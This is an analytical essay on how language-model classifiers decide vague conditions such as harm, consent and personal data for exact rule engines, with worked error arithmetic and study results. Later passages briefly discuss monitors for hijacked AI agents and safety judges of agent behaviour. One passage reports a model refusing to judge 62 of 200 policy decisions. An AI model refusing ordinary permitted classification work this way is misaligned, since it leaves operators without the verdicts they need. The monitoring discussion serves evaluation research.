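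Joel Feinberg's *Harm to Others* (1984), a book about what conduct the criminal law may prohibit, treats harm as a setback to interests. A person has an interest in whatever she has a stake in, such as her health, livelihood or reputation. Passing hurt and offence do not count, because they do not set back her interests. For the criminal law, Feinberg also required the setback to be wrongful. A shop that loses customers to a better competitor suffers a setback but is not wronged, and someone who freely consented to a risk usually cannot complain of a wrong either. On this account, a classifier must decide whether there was consent before it can decide whether there was harm. The account still requires a comparison, since a setback is always relative to some position that the interest would otherwise have had.

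An agent has to apply the norm before it sends the message, so it must also predict. A usable version of the predicate therefore looks something like this:

$$\mathrm{harmful}(m,p) \leftrightarrow \Pr\big[\,W_p(b) - W_p(m) > \theta\,\big] > \pi$$

The message counts as harmful if, with probability greater than $\pi$, it leaves $p$ worse off than in the baseline situation $b$ by more than $\theta$. The ordinary meaning of "harm" does not determine $b$, $\theta$ or $\pi$.

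Whether a message counts as harmful can depend on the baseline. Suppose an agent writes to a dismissed worker, "We can pay you 10,000 euros if you sign today", when the law entitles her to 15,000. The message leaves her 10,000 euros better off if she would otherwise have received nothing because she did not know her rights, but 5,000 worse off compared with what the law entitles her to.

The thresholds matter as much. Suppose an agent is about to tell a client that a freelance designer is ill, and there is a 3% chance that the client will then withhold a contract worth 20,000 euros to her. With the loss threshold $\theta$ at 1,000 euros, the message counts as harmless if the probability threshold $\pi$ is one half, but harmful if $\pi$ is 1%. Each choice is defensible in some contexts, and a model that answers "yes" or "no" has in effect picked one without showing which. The 3% is also a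 guess, and the file that would confirm it does not exist yet and never will if the agent decides not to send the message.

### Five sources of mismatch

A classifier's answer can fail to match the predicate for at least five reasons.

1. Misreading: the text settles whether the predicate applies, but the classifier gets it wrong.
2. Missing evidence: some fact would settle the atom, but the text does not contain it.
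3. Borderline cases: the relevant facts are known, and people who understand the term in the same way still cannot say whether it applies.
4. Contested concepts: people use different tests for the same term, and each may be quite sure of the answer.
5. Change of meaning: the accepted test on the day of the case is not the one that the classifier learned or the drafter had in mind.

Borderline cases and contested concepts both produce disagreement. A person judging a borderline case may waver, or answer differently next week. People disputing a contested concept do not waver, because each is defending a view of what the term is for. The philosopher W. B. Gallie wrote in 1956 of "essentially contested concepts", such as "art" and "democracy".

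A change of meaning is also easy to confuse with a change of facts. If better software makes it easier to work out who wrote an anonymous comment, the comment may become personal data under the same definition. In the SRB case, the accepted reading of the definition changed. In 2023 the EU's General Court held that the Supervisor should have examined the content, purpose or effects of the comments before concluding that they related to their authors. In 2025 the CJEU rejected this, because a personal opinion is necessarily linked to the person who holds it. A model that had learned the law from 2024 texts would have learned the General Court's reading.

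The table gives one hard message for each predicate and source.

| Source | Personal data | Consent | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading | "Jordan is down again, please restart." (Jordan is a server.) | "Sure, tell everybody about my surgery, why not." (She is being sarcastic.) | "You'll kill them tonight." (The recipient is a comedian.) |
| Missing evidence | "Participant 0412 has dropped out." (Can the recipient match the number to a name?) | "Anna says you can have her address." (What did Anna know, and has she changed her mind?) | "The sauce is fine for everyone at table four." (Does anyone there have an allergy?) |
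| Borderline case | "One of the night porters drinks on duty." (How few porters make him identifiable?) | "Maria is out this week", sent to the caterer. (Did "people" include caterers?) | "Yours was the weakest talk of the day." (Is this a passing hurt or a setback?) |
| Contested concept | "Device 7f3a opened the newsletter twice." (Is it enough to single out a user without a name?) | "She accepted tracking because the other version costs money." (Was that a free choice?) | "The test shows that he is not your father." (Can a painful truth leave someone worse off?) |
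| Change of meaning | "Comment 88 calls the valuation too low", sent to an auditor. (EU courts reasoned differently in 2023 and 2025.) | "He kept scrolling, so the cookies are on." (Regulators have revised their guidance on scrolling.) | "A quick smack will teach him." (Many people who once thought this harmless no longer do.) |

A message can belong in more than one row. With the note about participant 0412, evidence is missing if we don't know whether the recipient has a list of names. If the recipient could find the name with a week's work, the case is borderline, because someone has to decide how much effort is disproportionate.

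### What a perfect reader would still face

A classifier that understood every text completely, including irony, slang and what a writer plainly implies, would make none of the errors in the row on misreading, but it would still face the other four sources.

A language model would lack evidence as often as any other reader, because the facts it needs are outside the text. Access to the company's mailbox and databases would help a lot with consent and somewhat with personal data, though the model still wouldn't know what the recipient can look up. It would help least with harm, because some of the evidence does not exist yet and some concerns events that will never take place.

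A perfect reader kept supplied with new judgments and guidelines would have less trouble with changes of meaning than an ordinary one. It would still have to be told which date's meaning the norm uses, and in 2024 it could not have known for certain what the CJEU would decide in September 2025. With a contested concept, a perfect reader could set out the rival tests and what follows from each, but the choice between them belongs to whoever has authority over the norm. If the drafter has not chosen, the classifier's "yes" or "no" makes the choice instead.

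Borderline cases, such as the remark about the night porter, would also remain, and a perfect reader allowed to answer only "true" or "false" would have to pick one. It would probably score below 100% against reference labels, because in such cases the label is only one of the answers a competent person might have given.

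## How do classification errors pass through exact rules?

Real classifiers make mistakes, and the rule engine works with whatever truth values it gets. Let $a$ be the true values of all the atoms in a case, $\hat a$ the classifier's answers, and $f$ the formula. Logic guarantees that if $\hat a = a$, then $f(\hat a) = f(a)$. So if the classifier gets every atom right, meaning that its answers match the reference labels, the engine reaches the verdict that the norm prescribes. This holds for every formula and every case, but it does not determine how often the classifier gets every atom right.

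Chen, Vergari and Zhao (2026) demonstrated the guarantee on images in *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* They compiled rules into a circuit, a network of logical gates that evaluates a formula exactly. They then took the correct labels for each image, flipped each label at random with a fixed probability, and gave the resulting labels to the circuit. Every answer was right when no labels were flipped. Accuracy fell as more labels were flipped, but never below the share of images whose labels were all correct.

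A real model may often fail to meet this condition. One of their tasks was to decide from a dashcam picture whether a car may go forward, stop or turn, using 21 yes-or-no labels such as whether the light is green. After fine-tuning, a vision-language model got all the labels right in 37% of the test pictures. The model may still be accurate on individual labels. A model that got each label right 95% of the time, independently of the others, would get all 21 right in only 34% of pictures, because $0.95^{21} \approx 0.34$.

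### Sensitivity, specificity and base rate

Two classifiers that are both 95% accurate can make very different mistakes, so the arithmetic needs a separate figure for each kind of mistake. Sensitivity ($s$) is the probability that the classifier answers "true" when the atom is true. Specificity ($q$) is the probability that it answers "false" when the atom is false. The base rate is the share of cases in which the atom is true or, for a verdict, the share of cases that are violations. If the base rate is 2%, a classifier that always answers "false" is right 98% of the time, even though it misses every case in which the atom is true.

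These terms come from medical testing. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou, 2025) analyzes a rule that requires every test to be positive for a positive diagnosis and a rule that requires only one. A coronavirus survey in Vienna used the first rule with three tests, and one in Santiago used the second with four. However, all these tests check whether a person has or has had the same disease, whereas the atoms of a norm are separate facts. A lawful message can therefore satisfy most of a norm's conditions and fail just one, so the probability of a false alarm depends on how many conditions are false.

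### "And", "or" and "unless"

Take a norm with $n$ conditions joined by "and", and suppose that the classifier's errors are independent. If all the conditions are true, the engine reports the violation only if the classifier recognises every one of them, which happens with probability

$$s_1 s_2 \cdots s_n.$$

Suppose a norm is violated only when ten conditions all hold, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 0.95 for each. If its errors are independent, it detects all ten conditions in $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$ of violations, so it misses about four in ten. To detect 95% of violations, it would need a sensitivity of about 99.5% on every condition.

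False alarms are much rarer under "and". If exactly one of the ten conditions is false, a false alarm requires the classifier to get that one wrong and the other nine right, which happens in about 3% of such cases ($0.05 \times 0.95^9$). If two are false, it happens in fewer than 0.2%. Nearly all false alarms therefore come from cases one condition short of a violation.

Von Cossel describes the misses as a drawback of strict logic trees. One wrong "no" on a mandatory element defeats the whole classification, and no later step can correct it, whereas a purely neural system weighs the evidence and can absorb partial mistakes. *Analytica* (2026), which presents a system that builds an analysis from estimates of how plausible each proposition is, favors weighted sums over logical gates because small errors in the inputs cause only small errors in the output. But a weighted sum expresses a different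 norm. In the norm about messages, a sufficiently intimate disclosure could then outweigh the person's consent, which the drafter never intended.

With "or", the pattern is reversed. When any of $n$ conditions is enough and none of them holds, the probability of a false alarm is

$$1 - q_1 q_2 \cdots q_n,$$

which for ten conditions with a specificity of 0.95 is about 40%. Long lists of alternatives are common in content policies. *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (2026) contains one on disruptive behaviour. A message breaks it if it is about a group, concerns at least one of seven characteristics (ethnicity, gender and so on), and shows at least one of five kinds of hostility, such as humiliation or violence. Suppose somebody writes a friendly message about an ethnic group, and that the classifier has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95 on all thirteen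 conditions. The group and the ethnicity are really there, so the first two parts nearly always come out true. The probability that at least one of the five hostility questions gets a wrong "yes" is 23%, and overall about 21% of such friendly messages would raise an alarm.

The paper uses the same policy to argue that a mistake about one condition need not change the verdict. For instance, the model may wrongly say "yes" to gender, but gender is only one item in an "or". *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (2026) likewise finds that "or" can tolerate some wrong judgments, while a single one can break "and" or "neither/nor". An "or" tolerates a wrong "yes" when another item on the list really applies. When none does, the wrong "yes" makes the whole list true, and only another part of the formula can prevent the alarm.

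The effect remains when probabilities replace yes and no. If ten rules each have a 10% probability of being broken, a program that treats them as independent will report a 65% probability that at least one is. *PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this accumulation by acting on the most probable violation.

"Unless" adds a negation, which swaps the effects of the two error types. Suppose a norm forbids $A$ unless the exception $E$ applies, so a violation is $V = A \land \lnot E$. If the classifier misses a real exception, the engine raises a false alarm. If the classifier wrongly finds an exception, the engine permits a violation. Operators are far more likely to notice the false alarm, since somebody usually complains or reviews it, while a wrong permission looks the same as a right one. So if violations are the main worry, exceptions need high specificity, and more so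 as their number grows, because any of them can let a violation through. With five exceptions, and 0.95 for every sensitivity and specificity, the engine catches only $0.95^6 \approx 74\%$ of the violations.

### Errors that change nothing

An atom is pivotal if reversing its value would change the verdict. Many classification errors involve atoms that are not pivotal, so they do not affect the verdict. *Lectures on noise sensitivity and percolation* (2011), a text on functions of many random bits, calls the probability that a variable is pivotal its "influence".

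In the norm $V = D \land T \land \lnot C$, consent is pivotal only for messages that contain personal data and go to a third party. Personal data is pivotal only for messages that go to a third party without consent. If the eight combinations of truth values were equally common, each atom would be pivotal in a quarter of cases. In practice they are not, so an atom's influence depends on the mix of messages as well as on the formula.

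When only one atom is wrong, the verdict is wrong exactly when that atom is pivotal. Two errors can cancel each other, or together make a verdict wrong when neither would alone. An error that doesn't change the verdict under one norm may change it under another that uses the same atom. "Contains personal data" might appear in dozens of norms about storage, transfer and deletion, and one wrong answer would be used in all of them.

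Gui and Shen (2026), in *How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?*, studied how far a wrong answer can spread in systems that save calls to a language model by skipping every yes-or-no question whose answer follows from earlier answers. In their example, three records describe the same publication. The model correctly classifies A and B as a match, then wrongly classifies B and C as different. The system infers that A and C differ without asking the model. One error has produced two wrong decisions, but a consistency check would miss them because the three decisions are logically consistent. Asking about A and C would have taken one more call, and a correct answer would have contradicted the other two, which could have revealed the error.

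Gui and Shen prove that, for rules of the form "if P then Q" with questions in random order, a wrong answer produces one wrong fact on average when errors are rare, the same as when no questions are skipped. An error that would corrupt $k$ facts takes effect only if its question comes before all the connected ones, which has probability $1/k$. The average can be higher when rules have several conditions. By their formula, if a hundred two-condition rules share a condition that the model wrongly judges to be true, the average is about nine wrong facts. Earlier answers usually rule out the error, but in roughly 9% of orderings it takes effect and produces 101 wrong facts.

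### A thousand messages

In this illustrative example, the two classifiers make errors independently. An agent sends 1,000 messages to third parties: 20 are violations, 180 contain personal data about someone who has consented, and 800 contain no personal data and have no consent on record. The personal-data classifier has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95, and the consent classifier has 0.90 for both. A lookup identifies the recipients as third parties without error. The engine raises an alarm when the personal-data classifier returns true and the consent classifier returns false.

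| Messages | Number | Probability of an alarm | Expected alarms | Expected alarms with an exact consent register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 20 | 0.95 × 0.90 | 17.1 | 19 |
| Personal data, with consent | 180 | 0.95 × 0.10 | 17.1 | 0 |
| No personal data, no consent on record | 800 | 0.05 × 0.90 | 36.0 | 40 |
| All | 1,000 | | 70.2 | 59 |

So 17.1 of 70.2 alarms are right, or about 24%. The engine's verdict is correct for 94.4% of the messages, but a system that never raised an alarm would be correct for 98%. Whether 24% is acceptable depends on what the operator does with the alarms. If someone reviews the flagged messages, the engine is a useful filter, because they find 17 of the 20 violations by reading 70 messages instead of 1,000. An operator that blocks every flagged message would stop about 53 lawful messages along with 17 unlawful ones.

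If the operator reads consent from an exact register instead of using a model, all false alarms about consenting people disappear, and the engine catches 19 of the 20 violations. But the share of alarms that are correct rises only to 32% (19 of 59), and false alarms among the 800 harmless messages rise from 36 to 40. The consent classifier had wrongly labelled a tenth of these messages as having consent, which cancelled some of the personal-data classifier's mistakes.

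If the operator could instead make the personal-data classifier perfect and keep the imperfect consent classifier, 18 of the 36 alarms would be right. Perfecting this classifier helps more because personal data is pivotal for the 820 messages without consent, while consent is pivotal only for the 200 that contain personal data. Multiplying each classifier's error rate by its atom's influence, the share of messages in which the atom is pivotal, gives $0.05 \times 0.82 + 0.10 \times 0.20 = 0.061$, close to the actual 5.6% of wrong verdicts. The small difference comes from messages on which both classifiers err. A drafter deciding which classifier to improve should therefore consider both how often each atom is pivotal and how often its classifier is wrong.

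Violations are also rare in this example, and this matters a great deal. With base rate $b$, and with $s$ and $q$ now standing for the sensitivity and specificity of the whole pipeline, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{b\,s}{b\,s + (1-b)(1-q)}.$$

Ignoring $b$ is the base-rate fallacy. If 80 of the 1,000 messages were violations and the other messages kept their proportions, 58% of the same classifiers' alarms would be correct instead of 24%. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether language models can predict unethical actions by AI systems, counts a monitor as informative only if it misses at most 25% of cases and at least 70% of its alarms are correct at a base rate of 8%. The pipeline in this example would meet the requirement on misses but not the one on alarms.

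Measurements on real detectors show the same pattern. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines programs that look for agents an attacker has taken over. One detector, given a random attacked run and a random run without an attack, ranked the attacked one as more suspicious 88% of the time. With attacks in 2% of runs and a threshold meant to catch 80% of them, only 7.6% of its alerts were correct. That share was 11.7% when all the runs without attacks were ordinary and 3.9% when all of them resembled attacks. In the message example, the share of correct alarms also depends on the mix of messages that break no rule. If 500 messages contained personal data with consent and only 480 contained none, the share would fall from 24% to 20%, with the same 20 violations and the same classifiers.

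### When errors are not independent

One model usually answers all the questions about a message, so if it misunderstands the message, several answers may be wrong together. Such dependence between errors can raise or lower the share of cases with every answer right. For the norm with ten conditions, each right 95% of the time, that share is 60% if the errors are independent, 95% if they always fall on the same cases, and 50% if no case ever has two. Böttcher and colleagues use the Boole–Fréchet inequalities, which give such limits when the dependence between errors is unknown.

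Dependence between errors matters about as much for the thousand messages. If every mistake about personal data coincided with a mistake about consent, 18 of 27 alarms would be correct, or two in three. If the two mistakes never coincided, 17 of 75 would be correct, or 23%. Coinciding errors help because of the "not" in the norm. A classifier that mistakes a server named Jordan for a person raises no alarm if it also mistakes some remark in the mailbox for Jordan's consent, so the message is correctly permitted even though both answers are wrong.

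Correlation between errors mostly does harm when an operator asks the same question several times. If three independent classifiers, each right 90% of the time, vote on consent, the majority is right 97% of the time. Dependence can erase most of that gain. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a stool test for bowel cancer that patients took twice. The first test found 9 of 10 cancers. If the errors were independent, counting a patient as positive when either test was positive should have raised the sensitivity from 90% to 99%. But the second test missed the same patient as the first, so the sensitivity stayed at 90%. Ten patients is a very small sample, but a test could plausibly fail twice on the same person.

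A second language model is not an independent check either. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers on some 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random choices. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. On yes-or-no questions, two wrong models always agree, so what matters is whether they fail on the same cases. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) suggests that they often do. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model reached 90.5%. If 15 voters were each right only 70% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right 95% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions,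 at least one of the 15 models was right, but the vote could not identify which.

### What survives misclassification

Some properties of a formal norm do not depend on the classifier:

1. The same atoms always give the same verdict. The same message may not, because the model may answer differently when somebody runs it again.
2. The engine never skips a condition. It cannot derive a violation of the norm about messages, for example, without a value for consent, though that value may be wrong.
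3. Conflicts between norms are detectable in advance. If one norm requires the agent to explain every absence to the client and another forbids mentioning illness, a solver can find the combination of truth values on which they clash before the agent has sent any message. Gui and Shen note that such consistency tests run quickly for some classes of rules, including those in which every clause has at most two atoms. Which conflicts actually arise depends on the classifier's answers.
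4. Every verdict is traceable to its atoms. In the example, a reviewer who opens the 53 false alarms will find that about 36 come from imagined personal data and 17 from missed consent, and will know which classifier to work on. The 2.9 missed violations have traces too, but nobody opens them unless the operator also samples the permitted messages.

When a model misclassifies the inputs to an exact rule, the verdict may be false and like cases may be treated differently, even though equal treatment is one of the main reasons for having rules. Chen and colleagues tested this with pictures of handwritten numbers that a model read and a circuit then added up. Colouring all the digits red hardly changed the results. Rotating each digit by ten degrees reduced the share of correct sums from 55% to 39%, and from 84% to 72% for a model they had fine-tuned to read digits. Rotation doesn't change the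 correct sum, and the circuit was the same throughout, so the additional errors came from the model's reading of the digits.

Wording can have the same effect on the norm about messages. Suppose Maria writes, "Feel free to tell people I'm out this week", and Tom writes, "No objection if word gets round that I'm away." They mean the same thing, but the classifier counts only Tom's sentence as consent. If the agent then tells the caterer that both are away, the engine reports a violation for Maria and none for Tom. Both verdicts follow from their atoms, and the trace shows "consent: false" for her and "consent: true" for him. A reviewer would have to compare the two sentences to discover that only the wording differed.

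## How reliably do language models decide vague conditions, and do they agree?

The error rates of 5% and 10% in the example of the thousand messages were invented. Measured rates for a single vague predicate are harder to find, because researchers need a reference label for every atom, and records of past cases often contain only the verdict. A recent study of Dutch insolvency law has labels for both atoms and verdicts.

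### Ten insolvency cases

The owner of a failing company may sell its assets to himself or pay a favoured creditor first. Article 42 of the Dutch Bankruptcy Act allows the insolvency practitioner, who takes control of the bankrupt's estate, to undo such transactions. *Machina Pauliana* (Boven, Behnke and Graus, 2026) gives the example of a director who sells the company car to himself some months before the bankruptcy and sets off the price against a loan he claims to have made to the company.

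The practitioner can undo a legal act if the debtor performed it voluntarily, it prejudiced the creditors, and the debtor knew or ought to have known that it would. If the other party gave something in return, that party must also have known or ought to have known. An act counts as voluntary if no statute or contract required it, even if the debtor had practically no alternative. Prejudice is judged by comparison with what would most likely have happened without the transaction, much like the counterfactual account of harm. The knowledge requirement is met if the bankruptcy and a shortfall were foreseeable at the time with a reasonable degree of probability. For certain transactions in the last year before the bankruptcy, the Act presumes this knowledge unless the other side rebuts it.

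Boven and colleagues wrote these rules by hand in Catala, a programming language for legislation, with help from an insolvency practitioner and a legal scholar. The program itself compares dates to check whether a transaction falls within the final year. It treats the vague conditions as yes-or-no inputs, which a language model fills in from a description of the facts and the dispute. One prompt covers voluntariness, another prejudice, and a third eight inputs about knowledge. The researchers ran the system with three models on ten court cases whose inputs and verdicts the first author had labelled by hand.

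They report an F1 score for each predicate, which combines two rates. Precision ($P$) is the share of the model's "true" answers that are right, and recall ($R$) is another name for sensitivity:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The ranges in the table cover runs in which the models received zero, five or ten earlier judgments. The number of judgments made little difference to the scores.

| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.5 | Mistral Medium 3.5 |
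|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary act (F1) | 0.82–0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Prejudice to creditors (F1) | 0.75–0.80 | 0.80–0.86 | 0.75 |
| Knowledge of prejudice (F1) | 0.16–0.25 | 0.23–0.25 | 0.10–0.11 |
| Correct verdicts out of ten | 6–7 | 7 | 6 |

The first two rows show fairly high F1 scores, but F1 doesn't count correct "false" answers. The published precision and recall imply that the act was voluntary in eight of the ten cases and prejudicial in six, and that Mistral's model answered "true" to both questions every time. A program that always answered "true" would therefore have scored 0.89 on voluntariness, the best result in the table. GPT-5.5 did better than such a program on prejudice, where it was right in eight of the ten cases in its better runs. On knowledge, the figures imply that the reference labels contain only five "true" answers in all. The models gave between 14 and 21 "true"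 answers, of which one to three were right.

Six or seven verdicts were correct despite the many errors about knowledge, probably because many of those errors did not affect the verdict. For example, it does not matter whether someone rebutted a presumption if the presumption never applied.

The outcome of one case, published in a Dutch law journal in 2014, depended on the debtor's knowledge. With five earlier judgments to consult, all three models concluded that this knowledge was unproven, so the program ruled that the practitioner could not undo the transaction. The court had ruled the opposite, treating the knowledge as established because the other side had not sufficiently disputed it. This was hard to infer from the description the models received, so a more careful reader might well have made the same mistake. Mistral's model also made a simple reading error: it placed a 2005 transaction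 within a year of a 2009 bankruptcy and so invoked the presumption. The program compared the dates and rejected the presumption, but the error remained in the explanation accompanying the verdict.

Another case depended on whether a debtor had prejudiced its creditors by passing money on to a third party. Gemini and GPT-5.5 cited the same 2014 judgment but reached opposite answers. Gemini applied the judgment by analogy and found prejudice, because the payment had removed money available to the creditors generally. GPT-5.5 distinguished the judgment and found no prejudice, because the payment only corrected a mistake by the bank. The court agreed with GPT-5.5, but Boven and colleagues consider both positions defensible.

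Ten cases are too few to rank the models or to estimate an error rate, and another lawyer might have labelled some inputs differently. The cases are also harder than usual, because a practitioner can undo a transaction by a simple declaration, so only contested ones reach a court, and most of the ten come from a journal that selects judgments for their legal interest. They are therefore weak evidence about routine transactions, on which the same models may do much better. Court records can also distort base rates. In *Automating Legal Interpretation with LLMs*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that in Chinese judgments that discussed vague legal terms such as "dwelling" in detail, the term applied more than ten times as often as it did not.

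### The same question in other words

A classifier's answer should depend on the case and the meaning of the norm, not on how the question is phrased. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 15 older models, up to GPT-4 and Llama 3, using 138 scenarios about insurance policies, such as whether a GPS device counts as a car "accessory". It put each scenario to every model in nine forms. Some forms swapped "yes or no" for "no or yes", while others asked whether the model disagreed that the policyholder was covered. Models reached the same conclusion under all nine forms in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. However, some of the questions contain double negatives that people also find confusing.

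Models of 2026 are much steadier, though not entirely so. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) studies models that read a safety policy and a record of what an AI agent did, then answer "safe" or "unsafe", which amounts to deciding one very broad predicate. A model rewrote the policy in ways meant to preserve its meaning, for instance by changing active sentences to passive or moving the exceptions to the front. Three people checked every rewrite for changes in things like scope, exceptions and burden of proof, and the researchers replaced any rewrite the three did not all agree on.

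A model can give different answers to the same prompt. When Weng and colleagues submitted an identical prompt three times, the rate at which two runs gave different answers was 0.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 6.8% for GPT-5.4 mini. For three of the four small models they tested, rewording changed significantly more answers than repetition did, by 3.5 to 7.6 percentage points on average. Moving the exceptions had the largest effect on two of the three, and for DeepSeek V3.2 the difference reached 9.1 points. In one example, an agent had correctly refused a plainly illegal request, and the judge called this "unsafe" every time. When the exceptions were moved to the front of the policy, the judge's answer changed to "safe". The second answer looks better, but none of the exceptions was relevant to the case.

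A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed its answers 6.3% of the time when given the same prompt again, and no more often when the prompt was reworded. Wording may therefore matter less as models improve, although one large model is weak evidence. Some randomness remained even in clear cases, which accounted for 31% of the changes in GPT-5.6 Sol's answers under rewrites that preserved the meaning.

The judges did respond to real changes in the policy, as a competent reader would. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one that covered the same risks, between 32% and 71% of the verdicts changed, nearly all from "unsafe" to "safe". A drafter who writes "should avoid" instead of "must not" in a predicate's description may therefore get a very different classifier.

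### Different models, different answers

Weng and colleagues gave models the same cases to judge, and pairs of models agreed on 63% to 88% of them. Human labels differ under strict and lenient standards for half of the cases they took from their main dataset, but for only about a tenth of that dataset as a whole, so two models would probably agree more often in ordinary use. When the wording changed, different models changed their answers on largely different cases, which suggests that these changes are mostly due to the models rather than the cases.

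Disagreement can also reflect different views of what a term means. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) ran more than 1.3 million artificial sentences through seven moderation systems of the GPT-4o generation, deliberately without defining hate speech. The systems' average scores for identical hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. Friendly sentences about "alt-right members" got 0.96 from Mistral's moderation service and 0.00 from GPT-4o. Mistral's service apparently scored the mention of the group, while GPT-4o scored what the sentence expressed about it. These systems are old now, but people would also disagree about whether praise for an extremist group is hate speech.

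More detailed definitions can help models agree on vague conditions. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, compared a one-paragraph definition of harassment with a document of more than 300 lines that rules on individual edge cases. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 disagreed about whether a conversation contained harassing material in 47 per 1,000 conversations with the paragraph and 1.5 per 1,000 with the long document. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) reports that most pairs of models agreed more often when they received detailed moderation rules, though they still agreed less on posts that broke the rules or came close to breaking them than on other posts.

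Berlin and Swanda's figures need some caution. Most of the conversations were harmless, and two models that almost always answer "no" will almost always agree. The models could also agree and both be wrong. Berlin and Swanda work for Cisco, which sells AI security products, and they have not published the long documents, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. Still, the thirtyfold drop in disagreement is hard to explain unless a good part of the earlier disagreement came from the definition.

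Berlin and Swanda checked a random sample of the 191 disagreements that remained among the three strongest models and found that most were genuinely ambiguous. Each model cited a different provision of the document. For instance, one rule treated the presence of a slur as decisive, while another exempted educational material. A human adjudicator could choose between them only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user, which the document did not specify.

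A newer result is more encouraging. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) compared the majority answer of three models with an exact flag computed from an agent's recorded actions. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon each judged whether the agent had broken a policy. Their majority answer matched the flag in 96% of 196 decisions, including every violation, but in only 85% of decisions where the agent had been about equally likely to act either way. A program could decide this predicate from recorded facts, so it was probably much less vague than "harm" or "prejudice". Fable also refused to judge 62 of the 200 decisions, including 43 violations, which is a serious defect in a classifier that has to supply an atom for every case.

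Restricting models to clear cases or clear predicates is difficult because models disagree about which ones are clear. In *Not Self-Decidable* (2026), four models sorted predicates from regulatory texts by whether software could check them. They disagreed on 65% of the predicates from the EU's AI Act and on 52% of those from the rules of FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was between 0.20 and 0.50. In regulatory texts, 97% of the predicates that all the models called checkable were in fact checkable. In rules about software agents, only 83% were, because the models made the same mistake.

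### What the reference labels are worth

Accuracy is agreement with reference labels that people produce. Berlin and Swanda had human annotators and models apply the same long documents to 392 conversations. For the category "non-violent crime", three annotators disagreed in 301 of every 1,000 conversations, compared with 84 for three models. For harassment, the rates were close, at 43 for the annotators and 38 for the models.

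Disagreement among annotators limits what a model's accuracy can mean. When three people split over a yes-or-no question, one of them is in the minority. If they split in 30% of cases, the average annotator contradicts the majority in about 10%, and so scores 90% against labels that their own votes helped decide. A model that scores 92% may be better than a typical annotator, and the difference between 92% and 95% may depend on which three people did the labelling.

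Human disagreement does not always mean that a case is hard, however. Berlin and Swanda examined the 91 cases in which the human majority and the model majority gave different answers. Some annotators had not marked a conversation as non-violent crime because they had put it in a neighbouring category, such as financial harm, although it could belong to both. Others had flagged death threats with no identifiable target, which the document excluded. A label that records only the majority's answer does not distinguish these misreadings from real doubt.

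Purushothama and colleagues avoided part of the problem by comparing the models with the share of people who thought a policyholder was covered, based on about 30 answers per scenario. If 17% of people answer "covered", a model that is almost sure of coverage departs from ordinary usage. If 50% do, neither answer is a mistake. In court cases, by contrast, the label is the decision of a judge who had authority to settle the question. When Gemini found prejudice in the case about the onward payment, its answer was wrong in the sense that matters to the parties, though a lawyer could have argued for it.

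### Ambiguity collapse

Each model in that case answered only "true" or "false", so somebody who had run just one of them would not have known that another reading was available. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, call this ambiguity collapse. It occurs when a term has several legitimate interpretations but a language model settles on one, bypassing the ways in which people normally discuss and contest the term's meaning. They use "ambiguity" broadly, to include vagueness. "Harmful" is ambiguous in the narrow sense because it may refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and even after someone has chosen emotional harm, it is vague how much distress is enough.

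Their example comes from Iowa, where a state law prohibited school library books that depict "sex acts". In 2023 one school district asked ChatGPT about the books in its catalogue instead of having people review each one. A librarian and a parent might have argued over whether a discreet passage in a novel depicts a sex act, but that argument need not happen when ChatGPT gives a yes or no for each title.

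People also choose one reading where several are possible, and courts do so every day. Gur-Arieh and colleagues reply that a model does it cheaply and on a large scale, that users often take its answer as final, and that it lacks the procedures through which people can challenge an institution's decision. They accept that a model must often choose one meaning to be useful. Their paper classifies risks and illustrates them with examples, but it does not measure how often choosing a single reading causes harm.

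When a rule engine accepts only yes or no, the model has to collapse the two readings into one, even if its explanation mentions the other. Asking several models can expose some of these cases, as it did with the onward payment. But if the models share a habit of interpretation, they will agree on one reading, and nothing will show that there was another. Gur-Arieh and colleagues list this uniformity as a separate risk, which they call monoculture.

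### Agents that share a norm base

Suppose the caterer also has a software agent, which checks incoming messages so that the caterer doesn't hold personal data it should not have received. This agent uses the same norm base as the company's scheduling agent, but a different language model. The scheduling agent writes, "Please plan for eleven on Thursday. Maria Keller is out this week", and attaches Maria's remark, "Feel free to tell people I'm out this week", as evidence of her consent. The scheduling agent's model interprets "people" as anyone who needs to know, so the consent atom is true and the engine returns "permitted". The caterer's model interprets it as only Maria's colleagues, so the caterer's engine returns "violation".

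The two agents can exchange their traces and see that they agree about personal data and the third party and disagree only about consent. The rules cannot resolve that disagreement, because each engine can confirm that the other's verdict follows from the other's atoms, and both readings of "people" are defensible.

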